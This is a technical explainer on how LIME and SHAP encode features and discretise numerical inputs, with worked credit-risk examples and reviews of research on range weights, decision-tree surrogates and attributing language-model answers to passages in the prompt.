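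The same coding appears in the first illustration of the 2016 LIME paper. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The patient has no fatigue, so the "no fatigue" feature is 1, and its weight is negative. If the feature were coded as "fatigue" instead, its weight would be positive.

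The Stack Overflow example probably has another problem. The name LandUse6 suggests one column from a one-hot encoding, and LIME draws the value of each column separately. If there are six equally common land uses, each with its own column, only 40% of the variations have exactly one land use. About a third have none, and about a quarter have two or more. The weight on "LandUse6 = 0" therefore partly reflects the black-box model's predictions for impossible plots. The mushroom tutorial avoids this by giving LIME the odour as a single column and converting it to one-hot columns only when querying the forest.

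### Known to be zero, or not known

In SHAP, as noted earlier, a 1 means that a feature's value is known, and a 0 means that it is not. The codings therefore give different numbers for a review that does not contain "bad":

| Coding | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 0 | "bad" in a review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column in the data | The review contains the word | The review lacks the word | 0 |
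| LIME for texts | The word stays in | LIME deletes the word | No feature |
| LIME for tables | Same value as the explained row | A different value | 1, for the statement "bad = 0" |
| SHAP | The value is known | The value is unknown | 1, with a known value of 0 |

Lundberg and Lee's "missingness" condition gives no credit to a feature coded 0 at the explained input. The code is 0 when the feature's value is unknown and 1 when it is known, even if that value is itself 0. In the previous section's example, the count of "bad" is known to be 0, so the feature is coded 1 and the word's absence can receive its credit of +0.6. Lundberg and Lee also describe the condition as a rule about features "missing in the original input", which could be misread as denying credit to any word missing from a review. In a complete row every value is known, so missingness has no effect on any feature.

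The distinction matters when data are incomplete. Suppose a linear model predicts the risk of heart disease, smoking adds 10 percentage points, and 20% of the people in the background data smoke. For someone who answered that they do not smoke, SHAP's contribution is 10 × (0 − 0.2) = −2 points. For someone who skipped the question, the missingness property requires a contribution of zero. But many data sets record a skipped question as 0. SHAP then treats the blank as a known "no" and assigns −2 points, although nobody knows whether this person smokes.

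Lundberg and Lee describe a mapping for LIME's word counts in which a 0 sets the count to zero. Under this mapping, a word that the review never used gets no credit, because its count is zero whether the feature is on or off. The other method also uses 0 for "off", but there it means that the count is unknown, so the reference value is the average instead of zero.

### Removing passages from a language model's prompt

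Deletion is now also used to find which passages in a prompt shaped a language model's answer, a use that the 2016 paper did not cover. Language models often answer questions from documents placed in the prompt, such as search results. ContextCite, which *SelfCite* (2025) describes, adapts LIME to this task, using the sentences of the supplied context as features. It omits a random selection of sentences, runs the model on the rest, and measures the probability that the model would still produce its original answer. After many runs, it converts the probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear surrogate with the lasso. The weight on a sentence estimates how much its presence raises the log-odds of that answer.

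The result explains the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among retrieved sources, states that its scores explain the displayed answer, not the reference answer that comes with some test questions. A misleading passage can therefore receive a large positive score if it caused the model's error.

Because every deletion requires another run of the model, much of the recent work tries to reduce the computation needed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that a surrogate like ContextCite's applies only to the passages of one example. Its method, AT2, instead learns to predict the effects of deletions from the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the text draws on the others. It can then score new examples efficiently.

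Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing each token individually from the full prompt. The direct method needs one run per token. The number of runs their algorithm needs depends on the desired accuracy, not the length of the prompt, provided the model meets a mathematical condition they call stability. Roughly, this requires the effects of interactions among many tokens to fade quickly. They found results consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task, so evidence for larger models and longer documents is still limited.

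Liaw and colleagues reverse LIME's coding, so 1 marks a removed token and 0 marks one that remains. The full prompt is therefore all zeros, and changing a token's code from 0 to 1 has a negative effect if the token supports the answer. The algorithm also needs values in between, such as 0.5 for a half-removed token. Text cannot contain half a token, so they gradually mask the model's attention to it. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to define partial removal, and that some definitions would violate the stability condition.

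A passage's score also depends on which other passages remain. Suppose two passages both state the answer, and the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.9 if it sees either or both, and 0.1 if it sees neither. Removing one passage from the full prompt changes nothing, so each scores zero. A Shapley value instead averages a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. The first passage added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 0.4. If the model needs both passages to reach 0.9 and otherwise stays at 0.1, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.8, but the Shapley values are still 0.4 each. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, acknowledges that treating the documents as independent is unrealistic, because documents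 found for the same question tend to repeat one another.

Removing a passage from the prompt also does not remove its facts from the model, which may have learned them in training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers trained to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. When the researchers paired facts a model had already learned with unrelated passages, the probes attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When both the prompt and memory could supply the answer, the models relied on the prompt in 87% of cases. A model may therefore take its answer from a passage and, once the passage is removed, give the same answer from memory. The passage would then get a weight near zero even though the model had used it.

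## Should numbers be shown raw or as ranges?

By default, lime replaces each number in a table with a statement about the range it falls in, such as "income is at most €33,255". If users set discretize_continuous to False, lime uses the number itself as a feature. This choice changes what a negative weight means.

An invented credit model shows the difference:

risk of default = 0.40 − 0.10 × t

Here t is the applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose incomes follow a normal distribution with an average of €40,000 and a standard deviation of €10,000. Each extra €10,000 then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. An applicant who earns €28,000 has a t of −1.2 and a risk of 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52.

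### Income as a range

With its default settings, the Python software handles the income column in five steps.

1. Find the quartiles, the three values that divide the people in the training data into four equal groups. Here they are about €33,255, €40,000 and €46,745.
2. Label the applicant's range. For an income of €28,000, the label is "income <= 33255.10".
3. For each variation, draw one of the four ranges at random, and then draw an income from inside that range.
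4. Record a 1 if the variation's range is the applicant's range, and a 0 if it is any other.
5. Fit the surrogate to these ones and zeros, and report the weight on the label.

For this model, the weight is the average risk inside the range minus the average risk outside it. People in the lowest quarter have an average t of −1.27, so their average risk is 0.527. Everyone else has an average t of +0.42 and an average risk of 0.358. The weight on "income in the lowest quarter" is 0.527 − 0.358, or about +0.17. Closeness weights would not change this weight if income were the only feature, because the software treats every income outside the range as equally distant.

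The applicant's own income raises the risk by only 0.12 compared with the average. The weight is larger because it compares people in the lowest quarter with people outside it, who earn about €44,200 on average. Multiplying the weight by 1 − 0.25, as for the winter day in the previous section, turns it into a comparison with everyone. The result, +0.13, is the average contribution of income among people in the lowest quarter.

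### Income as a number

The raw setting uses the incomes themselves instead of ranges. The software draws incomes from a normal distribution with the training data's standard deviation, queries the black-box model, and fits the surrogate to the standardised incomes. The draws centre on the training data's average income by default, or on the applicant's income if the user turns on sample_around_instance. For the credit model, both centres give a coefficient of −0.10, which is the change in risk for each standard deviation increase in income.

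A chart could show this coefficient, or it could show the coefficient times the applicant's t, which is −0.10 × −1.2 = +0.12. The two numbers have opposite signs, so a reader has to know which one the bar represents. According to the lime documentation, an explanation is a list that pairs each feature with its "local weight". The source code shows that the chart plots these weights without multiplying them by the feature values. Positive weights produce bars to the right and negative weights produce bars to the left. The bar for income is therefore −0.10 for every applicant.

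The program passes the applicant's standardised values to its display code, which never uses them. The software's tutorial also says that for categorical features the contribution always equals the weight, which would be odd to point out if the same were true of numerical features. The unused values and the tutorial's remark may both be left over from an earlier version that multiplied weights by values.

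The layout of the chart makes the coefficient easy to misread. For a model with two classes, the software prints one class name above each half of the chart. If the classes are "repaid" and "default", the bar for income appears under "repaid". A table beside the chart lists the applicant's income as 28000.00 and colours the cell to match. The bar only means that a higher income would lower the risk, but a reader could reasonably conclude that an income of €28,000 counts in the applicant's favour, when it actually raises the risk by 12 points.

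The software also plots each feature's weight but selects features by a different number. When the limit on the number of features is above six, as it is by default, it picks those with the largest product of weight and value, ignoring the sign. Suppose the applicant's debt has a weight of +0.30 and is 0.1 standard deviations above average. Its product is 0.03, while the product for income is 0.12. If there is room for only one of them, the software picks income, although its bar of −0.10 is shorter than debt's bar of +0.30 would have been. PiML avoids the ambiguity by plotting both the weight and the effect.

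### Five applicants

The table shows both displays for applicants with different incomes. The contribution is the number that the raw chart leaves out.

| Income | t | Risk | Raw weight | Raw contribution | Range | Weight on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | −3.00 | 0.700 | −0.10 | +0.300 | Lowest quarter | +0.17 |
| €28,000 | −1.20 | 0.520 | −0.10 | +0.120 | Lowest quarter | +0.17 |
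| €33,300 | −0.67 | 0.467 | −0.10 | +0.067 | Second quarter | +0.04 |
| €39,900 | −0.01 | 0.401 | −0.10 | +0.001 | Second quarter | +0.04 |
| €52,000 | +1.20 | 0.280 | −0.10 | −0.120 | Highest quarter | −0.17 |

The raw weight is the same in every row, so it describes the model but not the applicant. The weight on the range has the same sign as the contribution in every row, but its size is right only for a typical member of the range. Everyone in the second quarter gets about +0.04, including the applicant on €39,900, whose income has almost no effect on the risk compared with the average.

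### The case for ranges

According to LIME's tutorial, discretised features "make for more intuitive explanations". The tutorial offers no test with readers, but there is a simple argument for it. The statement "income is at most €33,255" is true of the applicant, so readers can read the weight directly, like the weight of a word in a text. A positive bar means being in this range raises the prediction compared with being outside it. Readers don't need to know the average income or multiply two negative numbers.

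The guide to the R package uses ranges to explain a cancer model. One patient whom the model classifies as benign has an unusually high score for "bare nuclei", and the guide reads the bar for that range directly as evidence against the benign class. A raw coefficient would have shown only which way the prediction moves as the score rises.

Ranges can also reveal effects that a straight line misses. Suppose a model predicts daily bicycle rentals from the temperature T in degrees Celsius:

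rentals = 5,000 − 10 × (T − 20)²

Rentals peak at 20 °C and fall off equally on both sides. If temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 40 °C, the quartiles are 10, 20 and 30. On a day of exactly 20 °C, the raw weight is zero because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, so the contribution is zero too. Yet the model predicts 5,000 rentals for that day, against an average of 3,667. Rentals average 4,667 in the range "between 10 and 20 °C" and 3,333 at other temperatures, so the range's weight is +1,333.

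Unusual cases are another problem for the raw setting. Suppose a table has ten columns and one applicant earns €120,000, eight standard deviations above the average. The software draws incomes around the average, so almost every variation is very far from this applicant. A variation that has an average income but matches the applicant in every other column gets a closeness weight of only about 0.003, where an identical row would get 1. The surrogate then depends mostly on a few extreme draws. With ranges, a variation that differs only in its income range gets a weight of 0.91, however large the difference in euros. If every variation has a closeness of zero, the R package stops with an error and recommends using ranges or a wider closeness function.

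Ranges also work better for yes-or-no columns that the user forgot to declare as categorical. If 20% of people smoke, all three quartiles of a 0/1 smoking column are zero. The Python software merges them into a single cut point and labels a non-smoker "smoker <= 0.00". The label is clumsy, but the variations still contain only zeros and ones. In the raw setting, the software draws values from a normal distribution with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the black-box model has to make predictions for people whose smoking status is 0.37 or −0.15.

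How readable a range is depends on its units. If a data scientist standardises the incomes before giving them to LIME, the label becomes "income <= -0.67", which means little to an applicant. The data scientist can keep euros in the label by giving LIME the original incomes and standardising them only when querying the model. The Python software also rounds cut points to two decimals, so a concentration between 0.001 and 0.004 would appear as "0.00 < concentration <= 0.00".

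### The case for raw values

A range feature takes only two values, so the surrogate cannot distinguish between people who earn more than the applicant and people who earn less. If readers know that the model's predicted risk only rises or only falls with income, they can infer the direction from the lowest or highest range, but this is much harder with a middle range. A weight of +0.04 on "income between €33,255 and €40,000" could mean that risk falls as income rises or that it peaks at middle incomes. A raw coefficient of −0.10 on income shows that the surrogate's predicted risk falls as income rises.

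The coefficient also preserves differences between applicants in the same range. A reader can use it to calculate a contribution of +0.30 for an applicant on €10,000 and +0.12 for one on €28,000, while the range gives both +0.17.

The cut points are also somewhat arbitrary. An applicant earning €33,200 is in the lowest quarter and gets +0.17, while one earning €33,300 is in the second quarter and gets +0.04, although their risks differ by only 0.001. The credit model has no threshold at €33,255, the boundary between the two quarters. That boundary depends entirely on who is in the training data, so adding more high earners would raise it even if the model stayed the same.

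Users of lime can choose other cut points, including deciles, which make ten ranges instead of four. The applicant on €28,000 would then be in the second-lowest tenth, roughly €27,200 to €31,600, with a weight of +0.12, almost exactly the contribution. However, only about 500 of the 5,000 variations would fall in that range, compared with 1,250 for quartiles, so the sampling error of the weight would be roughly 40% larger. There would also be nine cut points instead of three, and near each of them a small change in income changes the explanation.

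The entropy option uses a small decision tree to cut where the classes in the training data separate best, and makes at most eight ranges. These cuts are less arbitrary than quartiles because they relate to the outcome. However, the tree learns from the true labels, so its thresholds may not match the black-box model's. A user can also write a custom discretiser. This makes sense when people already know the thresholds, such as a body mass index of 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity, because readers can then recognise the ranges without knowing the training data.

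### The options in R

The R package lime, by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, is a separate program that follows the same general method. It also uses four ranges based on quantiles by default. Users can change the number of ranges, switch to ranges of equal width, or turn ranges off. If ranges are off, another option sets how the package draws new values.

The table applies these settings to the applicant with an income of €28,000, assuming that incomes in the training data range from €8,000 to €72,000. The weights follow from the code of version 0.5.1, ignoring closeness.

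| Setting in R | Feature shown | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four quantile ranges (default) | Income up to about €33,255 | +0.26 |
| Four ranges of equal width | Income between €24,000 and €40,000 | +0.14 |
| No ranges, values drawn from a density estimate | Income | −0.00001 |
| No ranges, values drawn from a normal distribution | Income | −0.00001 |

The first row describes the same range as before, but the weight is +0.26 instead of +0.17. The difference comes from how the R package draws incomes within a range. It treats every income between the two ends as equally likely, so half of its draws from the lowest quarter are below about €20,600, though few real people earn that little. The Python package draws from a bell curve with the average and spread of the real incomes in the range, and would give the same statement about the same model a weight of about +0.18.

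Ranges of equal width have rounder and more predictable cut points, but the number of people in each can be very uneven. In this example, about 89% of people fall in the two middle ranges. The applicant on €28,000 shares a range, and therefore a weight, with someone on €39,900. The imbalance is worse for a feature with a few extreme values. If capital gains run from $0 to $100,000 and most people have none, nearly everyone is in the range from $0 to $25,000.

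The R package can use equal-width ranges even when the user asks for quantiles. If at least three quarters of people have no capital gain, the quantiles have only two distinct values, the minimum and the maximum. The package then warns the user and switches to equal widths, so a person with no gain and a person with a gain of $20,000 get the same label. The Python software would instead make one range for people without gains and one for people with them. That turns the amount into a yes-or-no feature, and "Capital Gain <= 0.00" then means that the person has no capital gain.

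Without ranges, the R software by default draws values from a density estimate, a smoothed version of the distribution in the training data. It can also draw them from a normal distribution, as the Python software does in its raw setting. The two methods give nearly the same results for normally distributed incomes, but not for skewed data. If capital gains average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $7,000, about 44% of draws from a normal distribution are negative, so the surrogate is fitted partly to people with impossible values. A density estimate mostly avoids this, though smoothing can push some values slightly past the ends of the data.

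The weight in the last two rows is tiny because R fits the surrogate to the original values, so the weight is the change in risk per euro. The Python software standardises numbers first. With incomes in thousands of euros, the weight in R would be −0.01. The unit can also determine whether income appears in the explanation. When the user asks for more than six features, R by default keeps those with the largest absolute weights, and a weight per euro will be smaller than almost any other. Anyone who uses R without ranges should therefore put the features on a common scale first.

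R also measures closeness differently. By default, it uses the distance between the actual values, even when the surrogate uses only ranges. An income just outside the applicant's range therefore counts for more than one far outside it, which lowers the +0.26 somewhat. Using the actual values also means that two people in the same range can get slightly different weights.

### "Why this score?" and "What if the value rose?"

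An applicant who asks why the risk is 0.52 wants to know whether an income of €28,000 counted for or against the loan, and by how much. The contribution of +0.12 is the most precise answer. The weight of +0.17 on the income range is less precise but has the right sign. The raw weight of −0.10 is not an answer unless the reader also knows that the income is 1.2 standard deviations below average. Because lime does not plot contributions for raw numbers, its range chart is the safer of its two charts here.

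An applicant who asks what would happen with a higher income needs the coefficient. A raise of €5,000 is half a standard deviation, so it would lower the risk by 0.05, from 0.52 to 0.47. The range display would hide this change, because an income of €33,000 is still in the lowest quarter and the explanation would still show +0.17. That figure also overstates the benefit of getting just past the cut point, because it compares the lowest quarter with everyone above it, including people who earn twice as much. Moving from €28,000 to €34,000 would lower the risk by only 0.06.

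The coefficient is exact here only because the credit model is linear. In a nonlinear model, it describes an average slope over the variations, and a large change in the input can have a very different effect. The coefficient also describes only how the model responds when the income column alone changes. A real raise might change other columns too, such as savings or debt.

Querying the black-box model directly is a more reliable way to answer a question about one particular value. LIME's tutorial does this with a classifier of iris flowers. The classifier gives the original flower a probability of 1.0 of being *setosa*. Increasing the petal width to 1.5 cm lowers the probability to 0.48, increasing the petal length to 3.5 cm lowers it to 0.55, and doing both lowers it to 0.03. The separate drops of 0.52 and 0.45 add up to 0.97, the same as the drop from changing both, so the two features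 act independently for these values. The tutorial had already explained the flower using ranges, but finding the effect of these larger petals took three more queries.

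## How faithful are weights on ranges to the model?

In the credit model, the weight on an income range was the average risk inside the range minus the average risk outside it. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's weights on ranges are comparisons of this kind for almost any black-box model with numerical inputs. Its formulas show when such a weight describes the model correctly and predict several situations in which it misleads.

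### What the weights measure

The analysis covers the Python software's default ranges and sampling. It assumes that all columns are numerical, that the model's outputs stay within fixed limits, as probabilities do, and that the explained row lies within the span of the training data. It also assumes that LIME fits the surrogate by plain least squares and reports a weight for every feature. The real software adds a ridge penalty, but with 5,000 variations the default penalty makes almost no difference. Feature selection is a bigger departure from these assumptions, because the software may drop some features before the final fit.

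As the number of variations grows, each weight settles at a fixed value. This value is the model's average output for variations inside the range minus its average output for variations outside it, with closer variations counting for more in both averages. If the kernel width, the σ in LIME's closeness formula, is so large that all variations count equally, the formula becomes

weight = p / (p − 1) × (average output inside the range − average output overall)

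where p is the number of ranges per feature. With quartiles the factor is 4/3, which turns a comparison with all variations into a comparison with those outside the range.

For a linear black-box model, the weight on a feature's range is

weight = λ × [(m* − m₁) + (m* − m₂) + … + (m* − mₚ)] / (p − 1)

Here λ is the feature's coefficient in the black-box model, m₁ to mₚ are the averages of the values LIME draws in each range, and m* is the average for the range that contains the explained value. One of the differences is always zero, so the fraction is the average distance from the explained range to the others.

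In the credit model, λ is −0.10 and the four quarters have average incomes of about −1.27, −0.32, +0.32 and +1.27 standard deviations. For an applicant in the lowest quarter, the differences between that quarter's average and the other three are −0.95, −1.59 and −2.54, which average −1.69. Multiplying this by λ gives +0.17, the weight found earlier. SHAP's contribution for a linear model is also proportional to λ, but it uses the applicant's own income instead of the typical income in the range. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and the average weights matched the formula.

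They also prove that, for any model with bounded outputs, a feature the model does not use gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME draws each column independently, so restricting an unused column to one range does not affect the other columns, and the average output is the same inside and outside the range. In a test with a wine-quality model that did not use six of its features, those six weights were close to zero. The method of Aas and colleagues lacks this guarantee, because it can give weight to an unused word that tends to occur with an important one. LIME's guarantee depends on independent draws, which produce unrealistic rows when the real columns are correlated.

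### When a slope and a range have opposite signs

Suppose the model is f(t) = t², where t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At t = 0.3, the output is 0.09 and the slope is 2 × 0.3 = +0.6, so a small increase in t raises the output. For example, the output at t = 0.4 is 0.16.

With quartile ranges, t = 0.3 falls between 0 and 0.67. The output averages about 0.14 in this range and 1.29 outside it, so the range has a weight of about −1.14 (calculated before rounding). Both this negative weight and the positive slope describe the model correctly. The slope measures the effect of a small increase in t, while the weight compares the range with the rest. At t = 0.3 the output is rising but still close to its minimum. The SHAP value is also negative, at 0.09 − 1 = −0.91, because the average output is 1.

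Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes LIME's raw coefficient as a local slope per standard deviation of the training data. In this example, it would be +0.6 if LIME sampled around 0.3, and about +0.38 with the default sampling around the average. A data scientist who switches discretisation on or off can therefore see the sign change without any error or random noise. At t = 1, both would be positive, with a slope of +2 and a range weight of +1.14.

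A surrogate can give a correct comparison and still approximate the model poorly. The surrogate for the range from 0 to 0.67 returns 0.14 inside the range and 1.29 everywhere else. At t = −0.3 it returns 1.29, although the model's output is 0.09. If all variations count equally, the surrogate's R², a common measure of fit that gives the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is only 0.12.

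Ranges can fit even a simple model poorly. In the linear credit model, a surrogate built on the lowest income quarter has an R² of 0.54, and one built on the second quarter has an R² below 0.04. A raw surrogate would reproduce that model perfectly. For a curved model, a range can fit better than a raw surrogate. In the t² example, a straight line fitted to equally weighted draws around the average has an R² of zero, while the range has an R² of 0.12.

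### How the settings can change a weight

Changing the number of ranges can bring a weight close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg twice explained a ten-feature linear model's prediction for the same row, using training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. The weights were clearly different from zero with four ranges per feature, but all ten were close to zero with five, although the model used every feature.

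Their formula explains the result. With four ranges, a value of 1 falls between 0 and 5. The ranges have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so the average of the explained range is 3.3 above the mean of the other three. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The value falls in the middle range, and the differences between its average and the other four cancel out.

Garreau and von Luxburg object that a change in the ranges should not erase a meaningful feature. The zero can be defended, because the middle range has the same average output as the rest, and SHAP also gives little credit to a value near the average. But a feature the model ignores also gets a zero, so a reader who sees one can't tell whether the model uses the feature.

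Weights can also change sign at a cut point. In the credit model, the weight on income goes from +0.04 to −0.04 as income passes €40,000. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that such changes can make the weights behave erratically as a feature rises. Under their formula for a linear model, however, the weights jump in the same direction at every cut point, because the average m* increases from each range to the next. They therefore change sign at most once.

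Kernel width is a harder problem because it can reverse the sign for a single, unchanged row. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this with a nonlinear model trained on data about wine. An invented example shows how it happens. Suppose that having an income in the lowest quarter raises the predicted risk by 0.30 among people in the applicant's debt range, but lowers it by 0.20 among everyone else. If there are four equally likely debt ranges and the kernel is wide, the weight on low income is

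0.25 × 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.20 = −0.075

Now suppose the kernel is so narrow that a variation counts only a tenth as much when its debt range differs from the applicant's. Variations with the applicant's debt range then make up 77% of the total closeness, and the weight becomes about +0.18. Both weights are correct averages, but over different groups. The narrow kernel's weight is more relevant to this applicant, but LIME's chart doesn't show which kernel was used.

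Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel and consider the default wide enough. Narrow kernels need many more variations to give stable weights. According to their paper, all weights approach zero as the kernel width does. Least squares alone cannot cause this, since the formula for a linear model does not contain the kernel width. The ridge penalty in their experiments is a more likely cause, because it dominates when the closeness weights are tiny. A wider kernel keeps the weights from shrinking this way but makes the explanation less local, and local explanation is part of LIME's purpose.

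*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studied a simplified version of LIME and found that changing the kernel width could cancel an important feature's weight, even when the model was linear. The later analysis used the software's actual sampling and found that the kernel width has no effect on the weights LIME gives for a linear model.

Finally, a range can get a large weight even though the model is flat around the explained row. For example, in a grid with four ranges for each of two features, a model might return 1 in a single cell and 0 in the other fifteen. The explained row is in the same column as that cell, but at the opposite end. With a wide kernel, the weight on the first feature is 4/3 × (1/4 − 1/16) = +0.25, although no small change to the row would alter the output. Garreau and von Luxburg found such weights when they explained a decision tree fitted to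 a single bump.

This happens because the Python software measures distance by counting the features whose range differs, so a distant cell in the same column is only one step away. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a distance that also depends on the actual values, like the one the R package uses by default. They add that the problem is less visible with many features, because a row is then less likely to line up with a distant bump.

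### One code for many inputs

LIME's variations and codes depend on the explained row only through its ranges, so two rows in the same box, meaning they share a range in every column, get the same explanation apart from noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this by explaining different wines from one box. The model's output usually varies within a box, so a single surrogate cannot match it for every row there.

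One advantage of shared explanations is that people with nearly identical data usually receive the same one. Anyone who needs more precision can use narrower ranges or no ranges.

Sokol and Flach show that the ones and zeros lose further information, because they merge all the other ranges into a single 0. Ten columns with four ranges each divide the data into more than a million boxes but have only 1,024 different codes. In one of their illustrations, the model predicts red in the box to the left of the explained one and green in the two boxes to its right. The ranges separate the two classes, but all three of these neighbouring boxes have the same code, so the surrogate treats them alike.

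This coding also discards order. For an applicant in the lowest income quarter, the second quarter and the highest quarter are both coded as "not lowest". An analyst could explain one applicant from each quarter and compare the four weights, but LIME does not force the second weight to lie between the first and the third. The credit model's weights are in order (+0.17, +0.04, −0.04, −0.17) only because the model is linear.

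Using one yes-or-no feature per cut point, such as "income above €33,255", would keep the order. The three weights would then be the steps between neighbouring quarters (−0.09, −0.06 and −0.09). But the reader would have to add up steps to compare one quarter with another. LIME's single feature is shorter and is enough for someone who only wants to compare their own range with the rest.

Sokol and Flach's main objection concerns the way a linear surrogate uses these codes. With two features, every variation has one of four codes: (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) or (0,0). Sokol and Flach's 2020 preprint derives the surrogate from the standard least-squares solution

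(XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWy

where X lists the four codes with a column of ones for the intercept, W contains the number of variations with each code, and y contains the average output for each code. Multiplying this out shows that the outputs enter only through three averages: over all variations, over those in the explained row's first range, and over those in its second range. The surrogate has to match all three. Any pattern that leaves these averages and the counts unchanged has no effect on the weights.

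As a result, two very different sets of ranges can produce the same explanation, even if only one of them follows the boundary between the model's classes. Someone can also manipulate an explanation by changing how many variations fall into each range. In the credit model, an applicant in the second income quarter gets a weight of +0.04 when LIME draws the other three quarters equally often. With the same model, applicant and cut points, the weight would be −0.05 if 80% of the other draws came from the lowest quarter and 10% from each of the remaining two. LIME's standard sampling draws quartiles about equally often, so this is mainly a risk with custom samples. An outside auditor would need to know how the sample was made.

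LIME fits the intercept and the weights together, so variations that share none of the explained row's ranges affect both. Sokol and Flach's claim that these variations can affect only the intercept is therefore too strong. In the t² example, the high outputs outside the range are the only reason the weight is −1.14. Without an intercept, the weight would be +0.14, the average output inside the range.

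From the same analysis, Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three ranges per feature do not necessarily help. The borders of the explained range matter most, because the surrogate merges everything below and above it. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more ranges for greater precision. This is compatible with Sokol and Flach's conclusion, because more ranges help by making the explained range narrower, and two cuts placed around the applicant's income would do that too. The R package localModel already chooses ranges separately for each explained row.

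### Letting a decision tree choose the cuts

Sokol and Flach propose replacing quartiles with a decision tree that places the cuts where the model's predictions change. The tree repeatedly splits the data on one feature at a time, and each final group, called a leaf, is a box within which predictions are similar. LIME's entropy option instead cuts each feature independently of the others.

Sokol and Flach compared quartiles with trees on four data sets. The outcomes are classes in two of them (types of wine, and benign or malignant breast tumours) and numbers in the other two (Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes). They scored each set of boxes by how much the outcomes varied within a box, and larger boxes counted for more. For classes they used Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from a box belong to different classes. For numbers they used the average squared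 distance from the box's mean.

They tested a global version, with cuts based on the whole data set, and a local version, with cuts based on the explained row's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood included all rows within 30% of the largest distance between any two rows. An earlier experiment in the preprint used 60% and also favoured trees.

Trees needed far fewer boxes to produce equally uniform groups. These are the figures for the two numerical data sets, where "quartile boxes" means boxes that contain data, before the reduction to ones and zeros:

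| Data set | Version | Quartile boxes | Tree leaves needed to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Global | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | Local | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | Global | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | Local | 245 | 112 |

These reductions are large, but the test favoured the trees. A tree's cuts are fitted to the outcomes, and Sokol and Flach scored each tree on the same data used to fit it. With enough leaves, almost any tree can split its training data into groups that look uniform. The housing data cover only 506 census tracts and the diabetes data only 442 patients, so most quartile boxes held a single case, and even the global diabetes tree had about two patients per leaf.

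The experiment also had no black-box model. Sokol and Flach used the true outcomes instead, and argue that this does not affect the experiment's validity. Their results show that trees can adapt their cuts to a pattern in the data. Testing whether those cuts would make LIME's explanations of a particular neural network more faithful would require that network's own predictions.

Better cuts would still leave ranges merged if a linear surrogate received only ones and zeros. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend using the tree itself as the surrogate. A tree keeps the other ranges separate and can represent interactions, such as a low income mattering only when debt is high. A reader can reach any leaf of a balanced 64-leaf tree by answering six yes-or-no questions, and so does not have to study all 64 leaves. The tree is still limited, because each cut involves a single feature and the usual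 training method chooses cuts one at a time, without looking ahead.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already noted that their framework allows decision trees, and they called for a comparison with real users. Sokol and Flach's criticism of linear surrogates therefore applies to LIME's usual implementation, not to local surrogates in general.

An ordinary tree may still be a poor stand-in for the black-box model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, warn that such trees can be unstable and that their sharp cuts may not match the boundaries between a modern model's classes. Their neural decision tree starts from an ordinary tree, replaces its sharp cuts with gradual transitions, and adjusts all of them together to match the black-box model. They report that, on several benchmark tables, it reproduced the model's outputs near the explained row better than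 LIME's traditional surrogates did, but it takes more computation.

### What newer versions of LIME have improved

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton et al., 2025) surveys the many attempts to repair LIME. It sorts the problems into five groups: explanations that are not local enough, surrogates that fit the model poorly, results that users find hard to interpret, results that change between runs, and long computing times. The groups overlap, and fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, making an explanation more local can take more computing time.

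Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list fifteen methods, including the original LIME and their own. Ten of them keep some form of linear surrogate, and most of the changes concern the way a method draws or weights its variations. Several address problems described above:

| Problem | Method | Change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different results on each run | DLIME | Uses clustering instead of random draws | May miss subtle patterns |
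| Unstable and poorly fitting surrogates | GLIME | Draws variations without bias | Still uses a simple surrogate |
| No clear choice of kernel width | OptiLIME | Searches for a width that balances fit and stability | Needs much computation |
| Variations that do not resemble real data | MeLIME | Samples in a way that reflects the data | Requires domain knowledge |
| Models with complex local patterns | NDT-LIME | Uses a neural decision tree | Needs more computation |

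The most direct progress is on random variation, since a method without random draws returns the same explanation every time. But a stable explanation can still be unfaithful, because the weights that vanished with five ranges would vanish on every run. Better sampling also doesn't change the coding. As long as a method describes a row by ones and zeros for fixed ranges, all rows that fall in the same ranges get the same description.

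With the original LIME, sampling noise can change a weight more than the ranges do. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from US census data, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range and passed it to the same forest. Patel used 3, 5 or 10 ranges, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. For 120 people, Patel compared the change in LIME's raw weight on age with the change between repeated runs on the original ages. In four of the six conditions, the ranges changed the weight no more than a new random sample did. SHAP's contribution for age changed by more than its own sampling noise in all six.

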